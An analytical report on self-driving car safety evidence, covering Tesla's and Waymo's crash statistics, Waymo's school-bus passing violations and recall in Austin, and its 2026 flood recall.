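Tesla's best argument against restrictions is that its systems prevent more crashes than they cause. Its finance chief has said that a car using FSD is "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. If they are right, blocking the system on certain roads would make people drive unaided where it would have made them safer.

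Tesla also has some grounds for complaining that a crash with Autopilot on is not necessarily caused by Autopilot. NHTSA's staff found that another vehicle was at fault in 165 of the 956 crashes they reviewed. In 2026, the NTSB investigated a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The agency found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

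Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, attacked the safety figures in a letter to NHTSA in June 2026. The letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), relies mainly on an investigation by Reuters and on Koopman's work. It makes four objections:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an air bag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, which happen more often.
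- It compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been on within the last five seconds, whereas the federal reporting order uses 30.
- Its cars report crashes over a mobile connection, which a severe impact can destroy.

The first objection alone could have a large effect. Suppose that ordinary drivers have 40 air bag crashes and 80 tow-away crashes over a given distance. An equally safe Tesla fleet would also have 40 air bag crashes, but comparing those with the 80 tow-away crashes would make it seem to have half the risk. These objections make Tesla's multiples unreliable, and the true advantage, if there is one, is probably smaller, but they don't prove that FSD is more dangerous than an unaided driver.

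Even if an accurate average showed that FSD reduces crashes, FSD might still need limits. Suppose people use it for 99 million miles in clear weather and one million miles in fog. In clear weather, they have one crash per million miles, while unaided drivers would have two. In fog, they have ten, while unaided drivers would have four. The total with FSD is then 109 crashes, 46% fewer than the 202 that unaided drivers would have. Tesla could truthfully advertise that figure, but switching FSD off in fog would cut the total to 103 without losing any of the benefit in clear weather.

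NHTSA would need crash counts and mileage for each kind of road and weather to find out whether the real figures resemble this. In its July 2026 letter, the agency asked for the road type and location of each crash in poor visibility, but it asked for mileage only as monthly totals by vehicle model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual. It could not use those totals to calculate whether FSD crashes more often in fog than a person driving the same car without it.

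## Crash statistics as the case for expanding Waymo's service

Waymo publishes the kind of mileage figures that NHTSA lacks for Tesla and uses them to argue for expanding its service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public in November 2025.

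### From crash reports to a comparison

A raw crash count would make Waymo look much worse than it is, because robotaxi companies report impacts that most human drivers would ignore. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore counts crashes by outcome, such as any reported injury, an air bag deployment, or a serious injury or death. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault and divides each count by its driverless miles.

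Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average rate is 3 (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2). If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 5 (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2). If that fleet's rate were 4, it would look worse than human drivers on the unweighted average, although it would be safer than people driving in the same places.

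The comparison also depends on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either. In 2022, police across the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed cars per million miles with the lower figure makes the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

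The last step is to correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes 100 crashes for every 68 in police records. This raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction, it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for air bag deployments or serious injuries.

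### Results through June 2026

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random events, and allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even if bad luck had raised it to nine, the count would be far below 58.

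Waymo's injury rate varies less between cities than the human rate does. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's largest reduction, 90% in San Francisco, is therefore due in large part to the high human rate there. In Los Angeles the reduction is 65%.

The largest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of the expected 93. The reduction in rear-end collisions was much smaller, with 88 instead of the expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

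### Studies behind the method and outside it

Waymo's researchers developed the method in a series of peer-reviewed papers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues first applied it to 7.1 million miles in 2024. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their result as 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended their work to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types.

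Insurance claims are another source of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% relative to people driving the newest cars, so modern safety features explain little of the gap.

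The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurer-funded research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's mileage but judged its crashes themselves. They read the description of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They ignored the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. When in doubt, they counted the crash, which makes Waymo's record look worse.

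That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval, 60% to 75%), and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

In the study's two-vehicle rear-end collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice and another vehicle ran into them 13 times. They were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, though the data are also compatible with no difference.

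The two sets of figures differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the wider urban area, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes raises 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the streets where its cars drive. That weighting is reasonable, but it makes the human rate much less certain than the intervals in the table suggest. In a deliberately harsh comparison with the uncorrected 1.27, Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city, 0.67 per million miles, would still be 47% lower. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore open to argument, but it is hard to find a plausible benchmark that removes it.

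### Objections and Waymo's replies

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that air bag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, at least for the overall result.

A second objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average does not make a service "safe", and that comparing it with how well a person could drive is just as legitimate. Waymo says it would make more such comparisons if there were public data on the miles driven by sober or professional drivers. Some such data exist. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used state records on Uber drivers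 in San Francisco and found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed about as often as those drivers did. The study covered only about one million driverless Waymo miles and did not focus on severe crashes, so it doesn't contradict the later results, but it suggests that professional drivers would be harder to beat than the average driver.

The road types also don't fully match, even with freeways excluded. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. One-fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Nobody has published the mileage needed to work out crash rates for each speed limit. If fast surface roads are more dangerous per mile, part of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding them.

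Critics also worry about robotaxis that stop unexpectedly. Waymo answers that its figures include every case in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. The figures exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, which is defensible because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. But the comparison can't show whether stopped robotaxis cause more of these crashes than stopped human drivers do.

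Waymo's reply on traffic growth is weaker. Waymo says its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall. By its own figures, a human driver has as many injury crashes in one mile as a Waymo car has in 5.6 miles. The net effect depends on what each ride replaces. If the passenger would otherwise have driven, Waymo can drive several extra miles for each mile replaced and still reduce the expected number of injury crashes, but if the passenger would have taken a train or stayed at home, every mile adds a little risk.

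Most of the industry cannot be judged this way because it does not publish mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files federal crash reports. But the mix does not show whether a company's cars crash often. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the present data are not good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

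### How many miles are enough

When a fleet has had no instances of a rare event, such as a death, the event's rate can't be estimated from the count, so statisticians use the rule of three.

Let *r* be the true rate of an event per mile. The chance of driving one mile without the event is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

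e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After one million miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the event rate is about three per million miles. A fleet with a true rate of one per million would have a 37% chance of driving that far without an event. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per million, a fleet needs about three million miles without an event, or about 4.7 million if one occurs.

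Comparing death rates requires far more driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the U.S. death rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive between 214 million and 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

The national average is a poor match for city streets, however. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, so the upper limit on its rate was 6 per 100 million, almost three times the human rate. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

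Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so a separate count of deaths should soon be informative. Until then, the large drop in serious injuries is the best evidence that deaths are lower too.

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but new software can change the rate. Waymo combines the miles driven with all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. Combining them is sensible for judging the service as a whole, but it makes a sudden deterioration hard to see. A version that matched the fleet's average would have about seven injury crashes and 0.1 serious-injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. If a new version's serious-injury rate were several times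 higher, the statistics would probably not show it for months.

### How an average can hide a dangerous condition

In the Tesla fog example, 1% of the miles were dangerous. Danger in a rarer condition is even harder to see in an average. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 100,000 of them in a rare condition such as roadworks at night. On its ordinary miles, it has Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 67 crashes in total. In the rare condition, its rate is 20 per million, more than five times the human average, but this adds only two crashes. The overall rate is then 0.69, and the operator can still truthfully report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

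With the same mileage, the fleet could do much worse in the rare condition, with an injury crash every 320 miles, before its overall rate rose to the human average of 3.77.

Counting the rare condition separately solves the problem only if the fleet drives enough in it. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles in that condition without an injury crash (3 ÷ 3.77 per million miles) to show that it was better than the human average. Because only a thousandth of its driving is in that condition, it would have to drive about 800 million miles in total. A company that wants to know sooner has to seek out the condition or recreate it on a test track or in simulation.

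### How Waymo approves an expansion

Waymo decides beforehand whether its cars are safe enough for a new city, using what it calls its safety framework and safety case. It doesn't claim that its crash statistics prove the cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". It breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and tests each new combination of software and hardware against those criteria. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes three levels of assessment: the system's architecture, its driving behaviour, and the way the company operates it. Waymo says a formal safety review comes before any deployment on public roads, and that it has published the acceptance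 criteria.

One benchmark in Waymo's simulations is a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, which is a much stricter standard than the average motorist. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions can't measure how often the software would cause new kinds of crashes that no human driver had caused in Chandler.

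Waymo uses the crash statistics afterwards to check its review process. It reasons that if its reviews have led to good results in the cities it has opened, they will probably do so in the next one. Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 87% fewer in Atlanta, which supports this reasoning for surface streets in other large cities. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where Waymo has not yet operated.

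Waymo also argues against waiting until the technology is perfect. It cites RAND modelling in which releasing automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than holding them back for years. This is a strong argument for expanding a service with Waymo's record, but a weaker one for opening every road and weather condition at once, since a company can keep its cars out of those where their safety is in doubt and still prevent most of the crashes.

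Waymo judges for itself whether it has met its criteria, but in California it also needs its permits amended. After the DMV enlarged Waymo's area in November 2025, Waymo sent the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan. Cruise's case showed in 2023 that the CPUC did not require a company to have a better crash rate than human drivers before expanding.

### The evidence for opening the freeways

On 12 November 2025, Waymo began taking members of the public on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It started with some of its riders and planned to add more over time, according to the announcement reposted in Human Progress' *waymo takes riders further safely with freeways*. The surface-street statistics offered little direct support for this expansion because they excluded freeway driving by both Waymo and humans.

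The field evidence came from trips with employees, journalists and other guests. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* says these trips had been running for more than a year. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* quotes Waymo's claim of "millions of miles logged on freeways". This driving showed that the cars could handle a lot of ordinary freeway traffic.

Waymo's freeway record could not show much about severe crashes. Five million freeway miles without a serious injury, for example, would put the upper limit on the serious-injury rate at 0.6 per million miles, almost three times the human rate on surface streets. Some of Waymo's freeway miles probably also had a safety driver. Teoh and colleagues, relying on Waymo's research, assume that its driverless cars stayed off freeways until the end of 2024. If so, the earliest freeway trips had someone at the wheel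 who could prevent a crash.

Waymo tested rarer situations on closed courses and in simulation. It used the same software and sensors as in the city, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* lists these situations as traffic manoeuvres, system failures, crashes, and transitions between freeways and ordinary streets. Engineers varied the surroundings and the behaviour of the Waymo car and other vehicles to produce many versions of each situation.

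In a staged test, a team can repeat a tyre failure or a dangerous merge hundreds of times without hurting anyone. A closed course tests the real car, with its real brakes and sensors, but only in a limited number of situations. A simulation can cover many more, but it is only as good as its model of the road and of other drivers. Neither shows how often a situation occurs in traffic, or what happens in situations the engineers did not think to include.

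Waymo also used some of these variations to train the software. Success in a situation used for training is weaker evidence than success in a new one, and the published accounts don't separate the two. They also don't give failure rates or a count of driverless freeway miles that outsiders could compare with human driving.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human as backup. In November 2025, the public evidence gave more support to the claim that Waymo could drive on freeways than to the claim that it had mastered them. Waymo's crash statistics through June 2026 still excluded freeways because it had driven too few miles on them, and by then it had suspended freeway service once because of construction zones.

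## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. By the end of March 2026, at least 25 similar violations were known to have happened in Austin, Texas. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo kept its cars running at those times and relied on new software instead.

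### Videos from Atlanta and Austin

The Atlanta bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side, extended. The Waymo car came from a side street on the bus's right and stopped at first. It then turned across the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, which carries an investigation by the Austin television station KXAN. Waymo's account may explain why the car set off, but it doesn't explain why the car continued past the extended stop arm.

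NHTSA learned of the event from the media, because a car that hits nothing doesn't trigger a federal crash report. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. The Atlanta video prompted the district to review its footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late October the district had found 12 violations, none of which its bus drivers had reported. On 29 October it wrote to Waymo asking for $2,100 in unpaid fines and immediate action. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had updated its software. By 20 November the district's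 count had risen to 19.

Some of the cars in the videos stopped for the bus and then drove around it seconds later. Others passed the first of the bus's two stop arms before stopping beside it. In one case in November, a car waited for a student to cross in front of it and then accelerated while the student was still in the road. Children were visible in six of the videos KXAN reviewed.

### How a waiting car decided to go

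The defect behind Waymo's December recall, number 25E-084, was a conflict between two software requirements. A car had to wait for a school bus with its signals on, but it also had to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to make room.

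In Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco, a feature meant to clear the traffic lane similarly set a car moving when it should have stayed still.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November, all 3,067 affected vehicles received software that prioritizes waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. The update also included other improvements to the cars' behavior around school buses, which the recall report does not describe.

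The defect probably doesn't account for every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. By then the Austin district alone had recorded 19 violations. These began in the first week of school in August, about a month before Waymo put the faulty release on most of its cars. Waymo also wrote that its engineers found the defect while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that cars had occasionally passed them before the defect.

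This partly answers Koopman's question in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* about whether the behaviour was old or new, and why Waymo had not found it or dealt with it before the public did. Much of it seems to have been new. Waymo's monitoring detected an early departure on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta event, though the recall report doesn't make clear whether they were the same incident. The first cars got the correction 44 days later, and until then the cars kept meeting school buses twice a day.

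### The request to stop at school hours

On 20 November, the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), called for the halt to last until Waymo had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The two windows total eight hours and ten minutes, about a third of the day, and include both rush hours.

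Waymo could have done this quickly by narrowing its approved scope of operation, as it did the following April on the day one of its cars drove into floodwater. The district could not force Waymo to do so, but it could issue $300 tickets and threaten to sue. Twenty-five tickets cost $7,500, which is not much of a deterrent for a company of Waymo's size.

NHTSA took notice of the demand within days. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. There is no sign that NHTSA followed the email with an order. Eight days after the email, Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall. When the company announced it on 5 December, it said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not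 grant the district's request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The district repeated its request in January 2026, after further violations. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times. Meanwhile, Waymo planned to expand to Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

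The district argued that Waymo had previously assured it that the problem was solved, and that five violations had followed. Waymo was still working on a fix. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told KXAN that people who care about student safety should stop doing things they have documented to be dangerous. He also said that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

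Waymo replied that the updates had meaningfully improved its cars and that the cars had proceeded cautiously and only when nobody was in their path. In the recall report, it added that no collisions had occurred and that the pedestrian-detection sensors kept working while a car passed a bus. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

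That last claim may be true. Human drivers in Austin often pass stopped school buses illegally. The school district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and early December 2025, and Waymo's 19 violations make up about one in 350 of them. If Waymo's cars also made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, they broke the law about as often as other vehicles. If they made up one in 100, they broke it less than a third as often. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the report gives no figures.

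On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). No answer is public.

Even if Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses less often than human drivers, the comparison would be with drivers who were breaking the law, and a lower rate wouldn't make it acceptable to leave a known fault in place. One critic, quoted by School Bus Fleet, likened Waymo to a person who breaks the law 20 times. This is unfair on distance, since no person drives two million miles a week, but it's a reasonable way to think about the fault itself, because every car runs the same software and will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

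Waymo had a better argument that it doesn't seem to have made. Taking its cars off the road for eight hours a day would have moved some passengers into cars driven by humans, who have far more injury crashes than Waymo's cars do and also pass stopped school buses.

On 20 November, Waymo's refusal was defensible. The five violations that the district cited as proof of failure had all happened by 14 November, while the update was still reaching the fleet, and no later violation was known. But on 1 December, before Waymo announced the recall, a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Sneed's statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. Sneed concluded that the programming changes had not resolved the issue. After that violation,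 Waymo needed better evidence than its own confidence to justify its refusal.

The district's terms were hard to meet, though. No company can guarantee that a car will never break a traffic law. And a fleet that stays off the road during school hours meets hardly any school buses, so it can't produce the evidence it needs to return. Waymo could have gathered that evidence by putting a safety driver in every car on the road at those hours. If the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week had continued, there was only a 5% chance that the cars would go two school weeks without trying to pass a stopped bus, so two clean weeks would have been decent evidence that the update worked. There is no sign that either side proposed such a trial.

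The district and Waymo ran one test together in early December. The district lent a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

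### Before and after the update

The Austin violations can be sorted by date, roughly, from the district's statements and press reports.

| Period | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|
| August to 5 November 2025 | 14 |
| 5 to 14 November, during the update | 5 |
| 17 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 |
| Mid-January to the end of March | at least 1 |
| April to early November | no citations, according to Waymo |

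The update did not end the violations, but it is harder to tell how much it helped at first. The period from 17 November to mid-January had between five and six school weeks, excluding holidays, and the cars committed about 0.9 violations a week, compared with 1.5 before. With numbers this small, a fleet that had not improved would have a rate that low by chance roughly one time in five.

The later record is much better. The last violation reported in Austin was on 25 March 2026. Waymo said in November that it had received no citations since March and had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses. If that is right, the cars have gone about 20 school weeks without a citation, compared with the 30 citations expected at the old rate. By the rule of three, the true rate in Austin is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. The claim is Waymo's own,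 but the Austin school district could easily contradict it because every bus there has cameras. A lack of citations is weaker evidence in cities whose buses have no cameras.

Waymo has not said which later software changes made the difference. It has announced no change to its hours or routes around schools.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one in the recall. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January and reconstructed the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

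At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit, to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

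Waymo's defenders and critics can both cite this case. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and most of them passed it before the Waymo car did. But the Waymo car had already stopped, correctly, and only needed to stay where it was. The recall changed how the software chose between waiting and clearing the road, but it could not help here because the software requested advice from a person, who gave the wrong answer.

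The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Wrongly letting a car go is much worse than wrongly telling it to wait, because it may send the car towards a child rather than hold up traffic for a minute. It would be safer to let an agent confirm that a car must wait but not overrule the car when its cameras show an extended stop arm, although a car that misreads an ordinary sign could then get stuck. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the criteria by which remote staff may let a car proceed past a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet later reported that a Senate investigation had raised concerns about remote operators at self-driving companies more generally.

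The event also happened during the morning hours when the district wanted the cars off the road. The restriction would have prevented it, whatever the cause, along with almost any violation involving a school bus on its regular run, whereas a software fix prevents only the failures that engineers already understand.

Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB is investigating that incident too and has added the 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The board intends to issue safety recommendations, but by December 2026 it had published only the preliminary account from March.

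### NHTSA's recall query

NHTSA's evaluation lasted almost 13 months, against a target of eight. On 6 November 2026, the agency closed it and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that this is nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own fleet. The query is meant to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it.

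The agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, but it did not publish the number of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but marks the number of reports from Waymo and the total as confidential.

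In Austin the proportions are reversed, with 19 known violations before the update was complete and about six after it. NHTSA must therefore be counting many incidents missing from the district's figures, presumably from Waymo's own records or from other cities. It also uses a broader definition than the one used for traffic tickets. For example, its December 2025 request covered a car that passes a bus just as the stop arm begins to extend.

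The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if a fleet illegally passed 1.5 buses a week for 13 school weeks before a fix and 0.6 a week for 36 school weeks after it, it would have about 20 incidents before the fix and 22 after, despite a 60% drop in its weekly rate.

But even a 60% reduction would be a poor result, because nothing in the recall report suggests that the remedy was partial. NHTSA can ask Waymo for a new or wider recall if it finds that the remedy fell short. It already has the authority to demand the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which would settle much of the argument. As long as both figures stay confidential, parents in Austin and Atlanta have to trust either Waymo or the agency.

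## Waymo and flooded roads, 2026

In Austin, Waymo turned down a request to keep its cars off the road at certain hours and relied on new software instead. When one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio the following April, Waymo changed where and when the whole fleet could drive. It made that change the same day and left the software for later.

On the night of 20 April 2026, in heavy rain, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Waymo spent most of that Friday getting it out, using a trail that park police opened for the purpose, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

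About two weeks earlier, high water had trapped another Waymo car in San Antonio. The previous September, some had got stuck in floodwater with passengers inside during a storm in Phoenix, and Waymo had stopped service there for three days. Neither event appears in the chronology in Waymo's recall report, which begins on 20 April. Waymo may have had a good reason to leave them out, since the earlier cars may have been on slower roads or may have failed to detect the water at all, which would be a different fault. But Waymo left the report's field for the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders can't tell.

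### A recall without a repair

Waymo defined the defect narrowly in recall 26E026. On "higher speed roadways", a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The report gives no speed threshold for these roads and does not explain why the software behaved this way. One plausible reason is that a hard stop on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, while most standing water is shallow enough to drive through. Cameras and lasers detect the water's surface but not the road underneath, so the car must estimate the depth.

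The recall covers all 3,791 Waymo cars capable of driverless operation. The report describes the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so a remedied car differed from a defective one only in the conditions in which Waymo let it drive. In most recalls, the repaired product has a new part or new software. Waymo's software fix was still unfinished in May, although Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) described the recall as a software fix sent over the air.

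A restriction reduces how many cars encounter deep water, while a software fix reduces the share of those cars that fail to stop. Multiplying the two gives the number that drive in. Suppose a fleet would encounter 20 flooded high-speed roads a year and drive into half of them, for ten incidents. If new limits keep the cars away from 90% of those roads, they encounter two and drive into one. If new software then cuts the share that fail to stop from 50% to 5%, the fleet averages one incident every ten years. Waymo's April limits could affect only the number of encounters, so a car that still reached a flooded road would behave exactly as the one in San Antonio had.

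### Weather controls and maps

Waymo did not publish which roads it closed or the weather thresholds it used. In general, engineers mark a stretch of road as closed on the map, and the route planner avoids it, as it would for roadworks. A weather control applies the closure only when a forecast, an official alert or a sensor reading reaches a set level. In a statement carried by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo described the result as "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur" during intense rain.

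Waymo uses weather data from its own cars as well as official alerts. Waymo (2025) describes each car as a mobile weather station that shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in its city. Using such data to set operating limits predates the recall; Waymo (2022) listed it among the purposes of its weather research. Shared readings can catch a cloudburst that the forecast missed, but for standing water they mainly help later cars, because the first to arrive must recognise the water without them.

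Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Suppose a low-lying road floods on four days a year. A company that closes it whenever the forecast shows heavy rain might close it on 40 days, including three of the four flood days, so 37 of the closures would be needless. Closing it at any forecast of rain might cover all four flood days, but with 96 needless closures. Removing the road from the map permanently would also keep cars out of floods that a rain forecast can't predict, such as one from a burst water main. Each closure makes trips longer and sometimes leaves addresses that the cars cannot reach.

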